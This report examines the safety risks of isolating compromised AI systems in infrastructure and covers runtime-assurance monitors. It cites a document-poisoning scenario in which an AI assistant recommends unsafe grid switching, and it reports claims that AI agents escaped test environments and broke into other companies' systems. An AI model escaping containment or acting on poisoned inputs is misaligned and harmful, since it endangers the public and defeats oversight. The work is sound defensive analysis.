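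At Hatch, a change to one computer had a physical effect through a data link that the person making the change did not understand, although nobody was trying to isolate a system. Company technicians knew that some business and control computers communicated in both directions, but the engineer who installed the update did not know that a restart on one side would force a reset on the other. An analyst who restarts or disconnects an AI server may know just as little about the systems that receive its data. The lasting remedy at Hatch was also a kind of isolation, because engineers removed all network connections between the affected servers once they understood the link.

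Too much network traffic can also stop equipment. In August 2006, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama manually shut down Unit 3 after two water recirculation pumps failed. According to an NRC notice quoted by OODA Loop, the pump controllers had stopped responding, and another controller, on the plant's network, failed at the same moment. Krebs reports that investigators traced the pump failure to excessive traffic on that network. During containment, hurriedly scanning for infected machines or copying large log files for evidence could put a similar load on old controllers.

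CISA warns that adding AI to an OT network inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail. It asks operators to add these failure modes to their existing functional safety and incident procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system. The procedures could record what the receiving equipment does when each value supplied by the model stops arriving.

### Operators who lose their view of the process

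A grid control room might use an AI model to help operators interpret alarms by grouping several hundred of them into a handful of likely causes. If the security team isolates the model, operators have to sort through the raw alarms themselves, probably during a disturbance that is already producing more of them. CISA lists false alarms from AI as a risk because they distract operators and lead to further mistakes. Losing the model could have the same effect, even if every alarm is genuine.

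Operators may also have to do the AI system's work themselves. Suppose an agent adjusts forty valves an hour and a person needs three minutes for each one. Replacing the agent would take two people working full time. A supervisor working alone will leave half the valves unadjusted and have little attention to spare for a dose that starts to drift.

In the worst case, isolating an AI system leaves operators unable to monitor or control their equipment. In June 1999 a pipeline ruptured near Bellingham in Washington State, killing two children and an 18-year-old and injuring eight other people. Krebs reports that investigators found that a computer failure just before the accident had locked out the central control room, so technicians could not relieve the pressure. The lockout does not by itself explain why the pipe gave way, and no one had cut the computer off deliberately. But the accident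 shows that staff can do little with what they know if they cannot send commands. If every command to a pipeline's valves passes through an AI agent, shutting down the agent would leave the pipeline's operators in much the same position.

Staff can sometimes recover some of the missing information without the AI system. CISA suggests training them to check AI outputs against other sources, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. At the water works, someone could drive to the tank and read the gauge. The supervisor would then get a single reading, perhaps forty minutes old, which is good enough for a large tank but useless for a pressure that changes in seconds.

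### Losing control at a bad moment

If an AI system directly controls a water utility's pumps, disconnecting it can be harmless at 3 a.m. but cause damage at 7 a.m., when the pumps are running faster to meet morning demand. If the pumps stop abruptly, the moving water can send a pressure wave back along the main and burst a pipe. Even a well-designed fallback may start from the previous night's setting and suddenly change the flow.

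Isolating an agent partway through a job can also cause harm. Suppose it has opened a valve to fill a tank and plans to close it after twenty minutes. If the analyst revokes its credentials after ten, the valve stays open and the tank overflows. Engineers who write a fixed sequence for a conventional controller can decide in advance where it can safely stop. An agent based on a large language model may choose its own order of steps, so staff may have to read its log to find out what it left unfinished.

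A partial restriction can be worse than a complete one. Suppose an agent keeps a tank level steady by adjusting the inlet and outlet valves together. If the analyst removes only its access to the outlet, it can still let water in but not out. Problems also occur when a fallback takes over while the agent still has an open session, because both then send commands to the same pumps and each counteracts what the other has just done.

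The notice from Hatch includes a small example of a difficult takeover. One of the two emergency systems that restored the water level began to deliver an unsteady flow under automatic control, and the flow settled after operators switched the system to manual control. Although the system was built for this kind of emergency, it needed an operator's attention in its first minutes. A pump controller that has stood idle behind an AI system for two years may also need an operator's attention when it takes over.

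Automatic containment is more likely to happen at a bad moment, because security software usually has no information about the state of the process. MeriTalk reports that Walid Dimachkie, a product manager at Appgate, said at an event on 2 December 2026 that operators cannot let automated remediation run unattended in OT because it might affect the clean water going to a military base. Appgate sells access controls, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

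### Shared services that go down too

Isolating an AI system can cut off services that other equipment needs. The server that hosts the system may also provide those services, or the analyst may have to cut a link that carries them. For example, OT often shares logon services and clocks with the office network.

Cutting the link to a central logon service can lock out both a plant's staff and a contractor who has come to repair its pumps. At the event MeriTalk covered, Justin Chin of Ping Identity said traditional single sign-on has limits in disconnected operational technology (OT). He recommended registering contractors and partners locally beforehand so they can still log in.

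The loss of time synchronisation is easier to overlook. Suppose a grid operator uses an AI model to detect faults by comparing electrical waves at several substations, and the model's host also sets the clocks at some of them. Isolating the host would cut those clocks off from their time reference. On a 50-hertz grid, one wave takes 20 milliseconds, so a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured wave by 18 degrees. Equipment that relies on the comparison might then respond to a disturbance that does not exist or miss a real one. Without its reference, a clock that gains a second a day is off by a millisecond within 90 seconds. Better clocks stay accurate for hours or days, so problems may start long after the isolation and staff may not connect the two.

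In FedScoop's *How agencies can secure OT without shutting it down*, Mike Walsh of the security vendor Forescout argues that organisations without reliable information about their connected equipment have to use broad controls that risk disruption. Forescout sells tools that provide this information, but the argument is sound. An analyst who doesn't know which connections the AI system uses will tend to cut all of them.

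Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm's client alert, summarises a non-binding CISA initiative called CI Fortify, the same name as the Australian advice. CISA asks operators to plan for a crisis in which telecommunications, the internet, suppliers and other outside services are unreliable, and in which an intruder may already be inside their OT. An operator that has prepared to lose those services in an attack is also better prepared to lose them by isolating itself.

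Dependence on one supplier can spread a failure far beyond a single plant. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty software update that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, financial companies, news outlets and government offices, as Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* recounts. This was not a case of isolating an AI system, but software meant to protect the machines failed in many organisations at once because they had all installed it. A supplier that withdraws a cloud model after an incident would likewise remove it from all its customers at the same time, including some with no sign of trouble.

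### Services that cannot safely stop

Going offline for a while is a reasonable precaution for some services. In October 2026, AI systems helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. International Business Times UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that CISA urged organisations to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline until they could. Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* describes how many sites, including some run by governments, chose to go offline. This is probably the closest recent parallel to isolating AI systems on a large scale, although the AI systems here helped find the flaws and were not themselves isolated. People can usually come back to a website later, but even a short interruption can matter more for banks and airlines, which were among those affected.

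Other services have a safe state for only part of what they do. A fault in the US aviation authority's network in November 2026 led to a nationwide ground stop of more than four hours, International Business Times UK reports. Aircraft at the gate can safely stay there, but those already flying still have to land, and air traffic controllers need working equipment to guide them down. If an AI tool sequences arrivals, staff could remove it with little danger once the last aircraft has landed, but not while thirty are waiting to land.

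Stopping a water utility's pumps protects them, but if the pressure in the mains falls, dirty groundwater can enter through leaks and firefighters may find little water in the hydrants. In a hospital, an AI model might move scans with signs of a brain haemorrhage to the front of the radiologist's queue. If the security team isolates the model, the radiologist goes back to reading scans in order of arrival. No equipment trips and no alarm sounds, but a patient who needs surgery within the hour may wait behind a dozen routine cases.

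The best-documented example of a health service disconnecting its own systems comes from Ireland. The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public health services, with 54 acute hospitals and about 70,000 computers and other devices. At 1 a.m. on 14 May 2021, criminals set off ransomware, which encrypts data so that its owner cannot use it. Less than two hours later, hospitals began reporting encrypted systems. The HSE then switched off all its IT and disconnected the national health network from the internet.

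*Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), PwC's review for the board of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), was based on 14 weeks of work using documents, interviews and a sample of hospitals. It found that switching off the HSE's IT systems removed the attackers' access but also immediately cut staff off from patient records, clinical and laboratory systems, email and networked phones. Many went back to pen and paper and communicated by mobile or analogue phone, by fax or in person. The Stack reports that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services, including surgery and radiotherapy.

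It is hard to tell how much of this harm came from the switch-off and how much from the attack. The ransomware had already encrypted some systems, which hospitals would have lost anyway. The HSE also switched off systems that the ransomware had not reached, but leaving them on might have allowed it to spread. A count of cancelled operations cannot separate the two effects, and it would be wrong to count all 31 hospitals as harmed by isolation. The HSE was also responding to a human attacker, who had been inside its network for eight weeks, rather than isolating an AI system.

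Two of PwC's findings apply fairly well to isolating AI systems. The HSE had not listed in advance which clinical systems to restore first, so its teams could not begin with the most important ones. A hospital that shuts down several AI systems at once would face the same problem if it had never ranked them. The parts of the health service that still used paper records were arguably the best equipped to keep treating patients through a long outage, which suggests that isolation does more harm as staff stop practising the older methods.

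The recovery also took far longer than the HSE first expected. The attackers released a decryption key after six days, and PwC thinks recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without it. Even with the key, the HSE had decrypted only about 47 per cent of its servers a month after the attack, and it finished the rest by 21 September, 130 days after the switch-off. At the rates assumed for the chlorine model, losing a protective function for that long would add a risk of about 0.064 (1 in 16), compared with 1 in 680 for a 72-hour isolation.

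## When to isolate and when to keep running

Staff usually have to act on an alarm before they know what caused it, and many fall back on a simple rule. Security teams tend to isolate when in doubt, while operations teams tend to keep the service running until someone gives them a good reason to stop it. Both rules make sense in some incidents, but they depend on different assumptions about the plant, many of which staff can check in advance.

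### Isolate when in doubt

The case for isolating at once has four premises:

1. An intruder or a fault may have taken control of the AI system.
2. A system in that condition could do serious harm before staff find the cause.
3. Isolation would prevent the harm.
4. Isolation is cheap, and staff can reverse it if the alarm proves false.

An alarm may well mean that something has taken control of the system, but no alarm is conclusive. Real compromises are rare, so even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms, as the worked example below shows. If a plant isolates the system at every alarm, most of those isolations will be unnecessary.

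Serious harm is less likely to occur before diagnosis if the AI system can reach very little. The supervisor at the water works, for example, can refuse the pump adviser's proposals while the analyst investigates. If the harm is data theft, much of the data may have been stolen before the alarm.

Isolation may also fail to stop an intruder who is already inside. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the vendor Xage Security, says attackers often move through trusted connections, third parties or stolen credentials well before any crisis response begins.

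The assumption that isolation does little harm and is easy to reverse is probably the weakest of the four. Staff can plug a cable back in within seconds, but they can't undo what happened while it was out, such as a tank that overflowed or a brain scan that nobody read in time. Reconnecting also tends to take longer than disconnecting, because someone first has to show that the system is clean. A server that an analyst expects to isolate for an hour may stay isolated for a week because nobody is willing to approve its return.

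### Keep the service running

The case for carrying on has three premises:

1. Interrupting the service would certainly hurt people, while a compromise is only a possibility.
2. Even a compromised system will go on delivering the service safely.
3. If it stops doing so, staff will notice in time to step in.

A harm that is sure to happen can still be less serious than one that only might. If the tanks hold eight hours of water, stopping the pumps for one hour may inconvenience nobody, whereas a 5 per cent chance of sending the town water overdosed with treatment chemicals is serious. Supervisors may also misjudge which risk is worse because they have seen many interruptions and perhaps no attacks.

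The rule depends most on the assumption that a compromised system still delivers the service safely. An intruder who controls the chlorine dosing can raise the dose to a poisonous level while the works still meets its daily volume target. The supervisor can partly test this assumption with a measurement that the AI system cannot alter, such as a handheld chlorine test. A normal result is a reason to continue for the next hour, but it is weak evidence that the water will stay safe for the rest of the night.

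Staff may not notice trouble in time either. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a literature review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant reads manuals and incident tickets. An attacker corrupts one of those documents, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure.

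The two rules conflict less at a plant that has prepared for isolation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, under CISA's CI Fortify initiative, operators should be able to provide essential services in isolation for weeks or months. An operator who cannot yet do this has to weigh the consequences of isolating against the risk of continuing to run.

### Comparing the expected costs

A short formula brings the main considerations together. The operator should isolate the AI system fully, rather than leave it alone, if

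p × (1 − exp(−rT)) × L > d + cT

where:

- p is the chance that the AI system is compromised;
- r is the hourly rate at which a compromised system causes a serious loss;
- T is the number of hours staff need to diagnose the problem;
- L is the size of the loss;
- d is the one-off cost of switching to the fallback;
- c is the hourly cost of running without the AI system.

The left side is the expected loss from leaving the system connected until staff diagnose the problem. If serious losses occur at a constant hourly rate r, the chance of none in T hours is exp(−rT), so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−rT). The right side is the cost of isolating the system for the same period.

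Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a compromise on any given night is 0.001. The detector raises an alarm on 95 per cent of nights with a compromise and on 1 per cent of nights without one. Over 100,000 nights, there would be about 100 compromises, and the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also raise 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 nights. Even with a detector this accurate, only 95 of the 1,094 alarms would be real, so p is about 0.087 after an alarm.

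Suppose also that r is 0.01 an hour, diagnosis takes 24 hours and a serious loss costs $50 million. A compromised system would have about a 21 per cent chance of causing the loss before diagnosis is complete. Leaving the system connected has an expected cost of 0.087 × 0.21 × $50 million, or about $0.93 million. If switching to the fallback costs $0.1 million and running without the AI system costs $0.03 million an hour, full isolation costs $0.82 million.

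Full isolation is therefore slightly cheaper than doing nothing, but doing nothing would be cheaper if the false-alarm rate were 1.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Diagnosis time also matters, because isolation is worthwhile only if diagnosis takes between about 9 and 68 hours. At first, each hour of isolation prevents about $43,000 of expected loss and costs $30,000, but a shorter isolation doesn't save enough to cover the $100,000 cost of switching. A longer one costs more than it saves, because the cost of isolation keeps growing while the expected loss can never exceed p × L, or $4.3 million.

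### When a partial measure is better

The operator can also limit the AI system to read-only access. Suppose this cuts r by 90 per cent and costs $0.02 million upfront plus $0.005 million an hour in lost performance. Over 24 hours, the measure costs $0.14 million and the remaining expected loss is about $0.10 million, for a total of about $0.24 million.

Removing write access is much cheaper than either alternative and prevents nearly nine-tenths of the expected loss. Full isolation would prevent the rest, but the operator would pay an extra $0.68 million to avoid an expected loss of $0.10 million. With these figures, removing write access is the cheapest of the three options whenever p is between about 1.5 and 57 per cent.

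The next table changes one assumption at a time. Costs are in millions of dollars.

| What changes | p | Leave it running | Remove write access | Isolate fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.087 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| The false-alarm rate is 5 per cent | 0.019 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| A second, independent detector of the same quality also raises an alarm | 0.90 | 9.6 | 1.2 | 0.82 |
| A compromised system causes losses at a tenth of the rate | 0.087 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
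| The loss comes from stolen data, and the system needs no write access to send it | 0.087 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.82 |
| A compromised system causes a serious loss within 15 minutes on average | 0.087 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0.82 |

A partial measure fails if it does nothing to block the route by which the harm would happen, as the row on stolen data shows, but it doesn't have to block that route completely. In the original example, removing write access is cheaper than full isolation if it cuts the rate of loss by at least about 30 per cent.

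Partial containment also fails against a very fast attack. If a compromised system would cause a loss within 15 minutes on average, cutting the rate by 90 per cent extends that to two and a half hours, which is still too short if diagnosis takes a day. Some partial measures cause damage themselves, for example when an agent keeps control of a tank's inlet valve but loses control of the outlet valve.

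The row with two alarms suggests that after one alarm, the operator should take the less disruptive measure and look for independent evidence, then isolate the system fully if that evidence confirms the alarm. The evidence must be truly independent, because two detectors that read the same faulty log will both be wrong.

### Objections to the formula

Operators rarely know p or r. Few plants have recorded enough compromises to estimate how often they happen, and r depends on what an unknown intruder wants. It is easier to work out the values of p at which the best choice changes, then judge where the plant falls relative to them. An analyst who cannot say whether the chance of compromise is 5 or 20 per cent may still be confident that it is between 1.5 and 57 per cent, which is enough to choose in the example. But those limits depend on r, and if r is ten times lower than the operator thinks,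 leaving the system alone is the cheapest option, as the table shows. Since r could be wrong by that much, calculating to two decimal places gives a false sense of precision.

The formula assumes that the false-alarm rate depends only on the detector, but an intruder who learns that the plant isolates after every alarm can set off alarms on purpose. One false alarm a week would cost the plant in the example about $43 million a year if it isolated fully each time, and about $7 million if it only removed write access. An intruder can also wait for the morning peak, when isolation does the most damage, or stay quiet until staff restore the connection. Operators are less exposed to these tactics if they can afford to trigger their automatic response needlessly.

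The most serious objection is that many safety rules do not allow an operator to trade lives against money. If L includes deaths, an operator following the formula could accept a higher chance of killing someone to avoid a few hours of lost output. Rules that let operators consider cost usually require a minimum level of protection first.

An operator can have the safety authority rule out every option that leaves people without the required protection before staff compare the costs of the rest. Suppose the suspect AI system provides a protective function that nothing else at the plant can replace. That may rule out full isolation, because it would remove the protection, and continued operation, because nobody can trust the protection. The remaining option is to stop the process, if the plant is safe when stopped. Stopping may not be safe at a hospital, and staff would then have to choose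 the least dangerous option even though none meets the normal requirement.

### How much time operators have

The formula treats isolation as immediate, but at a real plant the alarm has to pass through several people first. Thapa and colleagues argue that operators should measure the time from the start of an incident to effective containment, a safe fallback or a handover of control. This includes detecting the problem, checking the alert, working out what it means, escalating it, getting approval, acting, and confirming that the action worked. Researchers mostly test a detector's accuracy and speed, which covers only the first of these steps. A fast detector can still lead to a slow response if it raises too many false alarms or if staff cannot tell how to act on its alerts.

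Delay can remove the benefit of isolation. In the example above, if staff need 12 hours to approve and carry out full isolation, the expected total cost is about $0.95 million, slightly more than the cost of leaving the system alone.

The CSIRO review is a qualitative synthesis of 226 publications, so it supports measuring the full time but does not establish how short that time should be. It also finds that infrastructure operators have little tolerance for false alarms, which is one reason they struggle to use research prototypes that intervene aggressively and automatically.

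Some security specialists think operators now have only minutes to respond. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, writes in POWER, a trade magazine, that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from incidents. He points to recent cases in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other companies' systems, apparently with little difficulty.

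If he is right, people will often be too slow to isolate a compromised system. Suppose the system takes 15 minutes on average to cause a serious loss and staff need an hour to isolate it. With the other figures unchanged, isolation costs about $5.1 million, compared with $4.3 million for doing nothing, because the damage has usually happened by the time staff act. Automatic isolation within one minute would cost about $1.1 million, but it would isolate the system needlessly ten or eleven times for each real compromise.

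Plants may not face attacks this fast. Simonovich gives no source for the 15-minute figure, and breaking into a computer is only one step towards damaging a physical process. Thapa and colleagues note that an attacker still needs to understand the industrial protocols, the process and the particular site. They found stronger evidence for AI that assists human attackers than for AI that compromises infrastructure entirely by itself. But their search ended in January 2026, before the cases Simonovich cites, which strengthen the evidence for autonomous attacks, at least on ordinary company networks.

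Simonovich recommends faster software fixes, divided networks, minimal permissions and regular records of a known safe condition. He does not conclude that operators should isolate at the first alarm. Thapa and colleagues similarly recommend restricting AI systems before anything goes wrong, with read-only modes, narrow permissions and human approval for high-risk actions. If the attack really takes minutes, limits already in place are more useful than a measure someone has to approve.

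### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

In May 2021 the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline had to choose, with very little information, between isolating its systems and continuing to run. It carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel through 5,500 miles of pipeline from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor, and supplies nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast. The incident did not involve an AI system, but the staff had to decide whether to stop an essential service because of a threat that might not have reached it.

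Joseph Blount, then Colonial's chief executive, gave a House committee the company's timeline in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021). Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office IT network. The employee told the operations supervisor at the control centre, who ordered the whole pipeline to stop. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55, about an hour after the employee found the note, and confirmed at 6:10 that every line had stopped.

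The supervisor did not need to ask the chief executive, because anyone at Colonial may stop work if they believe the safety of its systems is at risk. Blount later described the shutdown as a decision he and the employees had made, but in his written timeline the supervisor gave the order.

At that point the staff knew that criminals had attacked the IT network. They did not know how the attackers had got in, how far they had spread or whether they had reached the OT network that controls the pipeline. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), executives worried most that hackers might seize physical control of equipment. The executives also could not rule out a physical attack, so employees drove more than 29,000 miles inspecting the pipeline over the following days.

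At a hearing on 8 June, recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), Blount said the company probably did not know for days whether the attackers were in the OT network. A month after the attack, the forensic firm Mandiant had still not confirmed any evidence that they had been. Blount added that DarkSide, the criminal group responsible, did not typically attack such systems.

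The lines began returning to service on the evening of 12 May, about five and a half days after they stopped. Colonial normally moves about 100 million gallons a day, so the shutdown held up more than 500 million gallons, minus what staff moved by operating lines manually. Prices rose and drivers panic-bought fuel, some filling rubbish bags with petrol. Senator Josh Hawley put the number of filling stations without fuel at nearly 16,000. Colonial also paid a $4.4 million ransom, but that was a cost of the attack, not of the decision to stop the lines. The Justice Department recovered most of the bitcoins.

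It is harder to say how much of the fuel shortage the supervisor's order caused. Blount told the Senate committee that staff ran small parts of the pipeline manually and discussed doing so everywhere. They decided it would be quicker to repair the IT systems they needed to run it normally. The attack had damaged those systems, so Colonial might have had to stop the pipeline, or at least slow it down, even without the order.

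Stopping the pipeline that morning was reasonable on the evidence the supervisor had. An intruder in control of the pumps and valves could have caused a rupture, which can kill people, as one did at Bellingham in 1999. A stopped pipeline is in a safe state, at least for a while, and Colonial kept the lines under pressure so that it could restart them sooner. A few hours' interruption would have had little effect on the public because tanks and filling stations already held fuel. Mandiant later found no sign of intruders in the OT network, but nobody could have known that at 5:55.

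Blount's own justification is weaker. He told the senators that even a "one percent chance" of a compromised OT system made the shutdown worthwhile. At a probability of 1 per cent, the loss from a compromise has to be at least 100 times the cost of the shutdown to justify it. If five days without the pipeline cost the public a hypothetical $100 million, a compromise would have to cause at least $10 billion of damage. The first few hours of a shutdown are much easier to justify on this basis than all five days. Staying shut was a separate decision, which the company needed to reconsider as filling stations ran dry and its staff learned more about the attack.

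A partial measure might have been to cut the links between the IT and OT networks and keep pumping. Blount's written testimony does not mention whether the supervisor considered this. Pumping this way may not have been possible for long, since the company needed some of its IT systems to operate the pipeline safely.

Colonial could have made the shutdown less disruptive by preparing for manual operation. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company* reports that PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, inspected Colonial's control-room procedures in 2020. PHMSA provisionally found that Colonial had probably failed to plan adequately for manually shutting down and restarting the pipeline, and told the company soon after the inspections, before the attack. In May 2022 it proposed penalties of $986,400.

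*PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, a commentary by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, objects that the shutdown released no fuel and did not harm the environment. The firm suggests that PHMSA, a safety regulator, may have been pursuing political aims unrelated to safety. The shortage was a failure of the mission and not of functional safety. But manual operation also affects safety decisions, because a supervisor who can keep some fuel moving by hand is under less pressure to reconnect a control system that may still be compromised.

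## Operating safely without the AI system

After its shutdown, Colonial ran only small parts of its pipeline by hand, so most of the fuel stayed where it was. A security team can isolate a suspect AI system without endangering anyone if a tested fallback, such as a simpler controller or a trained crew, can take over before the process leaves its safe limits. Operators therefore settle much of the conflict between security and safety when they design the plant.

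The earlier cost example illustrates the value of a better fallback. Full isolation for 24 hours cost $0.82 million, made up of $0.1 million to switch to the fallback and $0.03 million for each hour without the AI system. If a better fallback cut those figures to $0.01 million and $0.005 million, full isolation would cost $0.13 million, which is less than removing write access ($0.24 million). It would also be cheaper than leaving the system alone whenever the chance of a compromise exceeded about 1.2 per cent, compared with 7.7 per cent with the original fallback.

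All this assumes that the fallback can take over from whatever state the AI system has left the process in. Control engineers have worked on that problem for decades.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known solution is an architecture that switches between a complex, high-performance controller and a simple, high-assurance one. The combined system has the features of the first and keeps the safety of the second. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Lui Sha chaired, traces the architecture to Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

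In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, change or delete any, and a small checker confirms that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the final list is always correct.

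A controller's commands are harder to check, because often nobody knows whether a given pump speed is right. In Sha's solution, a monitor checks where the command would take the process and rejects the command if the simple controller might not be able to recover from there.

At a water works whose AI system sets the pump speeds, the design would have four parts:

- the advanced controller, which is the AI system;
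- the simple controller, which is the fallback, perhaps a program that switches a pump on and off at fixed tank levels;
- the monitor, which selects the controller whose commands reach the pumps;
- the set of recoverable states, meaning the conditions from which the simple controller can still keep the process safe.

At least once a second, both controllers receive the sensor readings and each works out a command. The monitor then predicts the state the AI system's command would lead to by the next check, and passes the command on only if that state is recoverable. Otherwise the pumps get the fallback controller's command.

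*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. The recoverable states are a subset of the admissible ones. If the process is in a recoverable state when the simple controller starts, it stays within that subset from then on.

The difference between the two sets matters because a process can be within its limits and already beyond saving. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but it can't stop in time. For a car at distance d from the wall, with speed v and maximum braking a, the recoverable states are those in which

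h = 2ad − v² ≥ 0

If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it is recoverable at two feet only below about 7 miles an hour.

Engineers can write the switching rule for any process in the same form. Let x be the state of the process, and let h(x) be a function that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The monitor then applies

- the fallback's command if h(x) ≤ ε;
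- the AI system's command if h(x) > ε.

The margin ε makes the monitor switch before the process reaches the edge. It has to be at least as large as the fastest possible rate of fall in h multiplied by the time between checks, or the process could cross the edge before the next check.

While the monitor works as intended, it keeps the process in a state from which the fallback can recover. The analyst can therefore cut off the AI system at any moment without first checking what the pumps are doing. This is the strongest argument for settling at design time how to disconnect the system safely. Without a monitor, the fallback may be unable to recover the process. For example, an AI system that forecasts demand well might keep a tank nearly full all evening, and a simple controller that took over at the wrong moment could not stop the tank from overflowing.

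This assurance limits performance, since the AI system has to stay within what the fallback can handle. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one derived from the Boeing 747, whose control laws had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should fly only in conditions where the secondary controller could keep it stable. An operator who bought an AI system to run a plant closer to its limits will give up some of that benefit.

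### Runtime assurance in practice

Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, in which a separate mechanism checks a controller's commands while the plant is running. With it, engineers don't have to prove the AI system safe or repeat the safety proof each time a supplier updates the model. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the method adds confidence in safety, but engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

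They also describe a case from May 2016 in which a person was the main controller. An F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor told him three times to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system that the Air Force had fitted less than two years earlier levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. One rescue isn't enough to show how reliable such systems are, but no human fallback could have taken the controls in that time.

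Working out the recoverable set is the hard part. If the set is too large, the monitor lets the AI system move the process into states from which the fallback can't recover it, and if it is too small, the fallback takes over needlessly and the operator loses the benefit of the AI system. Engineers can calculate the set in advance, which makes each check quick, but the methods scale badly and usually give too small a set for a complex process. They can instead simulate the fallback from the current state at every check. This works better when the plant changes, but the forecasts become less accurate further into the future.

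*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The researchers calculate recoverable sets for different conditions at design time, then assemble the one that applies while the system runs. They also provide several fallback controllers, and the monitor can choose the one best able to recover. On a small wheeled robot, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, under a tenth of the control cycle, and the robot stayed safe when the researchers injected faults. Their model of the robot tracks only its sideways error and heading error. A water network has many more levels and pressures, so the result is encouraging for single tanks and pumps but provides little evidence about a whole plant.

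Some plants may have no fallback simple enough to verify beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that runtime checks can replace that verification. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16s without collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. An operator could use this approach with an older optimiser as the fallback, if the optimiser doesn't share a server with the system under suspicion.

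A Simplex monitor also needs a rule for handing control back to the AI system. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) recommends a minimum time under the simple controller, because rapid switching can make a process unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. This rule is not enough after a suspected compromise, because a steady tank level does not show whether the AI system is compromised. Staff therefore have to disable the automatic return until someone clears the system.

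### Handover time

A fallback also has to be quick enough. Suppose the AI system controls the inlet valve of a tank, and the water is 2 metres below the overflow and rising by 0.5 metres a minute. When the analyst cuts the AI system off, the valve stays where it is and the tank goes on filling:

time available = margin ÷ rate of rise = 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 minutes

The handover time is how long the fallback needs to take effective control. Here it is 6 minutes, because someone has to notice the problem, walk to the valve and close it by hand. The tank overflows two minutes before the valve is shut, so isolating the AI system is unsafe, even though the works has a fallback and its staff know how to use it. An automatic controller that closes the valve in 30 seconds would use up only 0.25 metres of the margin.

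Isolation is safe only if

margin > rate of rise × handover time

The table shows how the answer depends on what the operator has arranged before the cut.

| Arrangement | Time available | Handover time | Safe to isolate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone walks to the valve after the cut | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | No |
| An automatic fallback closes the valve | 4 minutes | 30 seconds | Yes |
| Someone is already standing at the valve | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
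| Staff have lowered the tank by 1.5 metres | 7 minutes | 6 minutes | Yes, with a minute to spare |
| Staff have halved the rate of rise | 8 minutes | 6 minutes | Yes |

The last three arrangements take time, and the suspect AI system still controls the valve while staff set them up. If the level keeps rising while someone walks to the valve, the tank overflows as soon as it would have after an immediate cut. These arrangements work when the AI system is behaving normally and the analyst has time to plan. If an intruder is filling the tank on purpose, only the automatic fallback is fast enough.

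The same figures show why the recoverable set depends on the fallback. With a manual handover, the tank is recoverable only while it has more than 3 metres of margin, so it had already left the recoverable set when the alarm came. With the automatic controller and a check every ten seconds, the monitor needs a margin of about 0.33 metres. In a tank 5 metres deep, the manual fallback would make more than half the depth unusable, and the automatic one about 7 per cent.

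Customers go on drawing water after the valve closes. If the tank holds 3 metres of water and the level falls by 0.1 metres a minute, the tank will be empty in half an hour. The closed valve is a safe state for only part of that time, after which the fallback has to regulate the level.

Operators should plan for the slowest handover they would expect on a bad night. A full crew at noon might close a valve in 3 minutes, but one person at 2 a.m. might take twice as long.

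### Essential functions and island mode

Standards bodies recognised the danger of careless isolation before AI was common in plants. IEC 62443 is a series of international standards on industrial control system security. The introduction to part 3-3 states that securing a control system should not put any essential service or function at risk, including emergency procedures (IEC, 2013). It warns that ordinary IT security measures, as organisations often deploy them, can create this risk.

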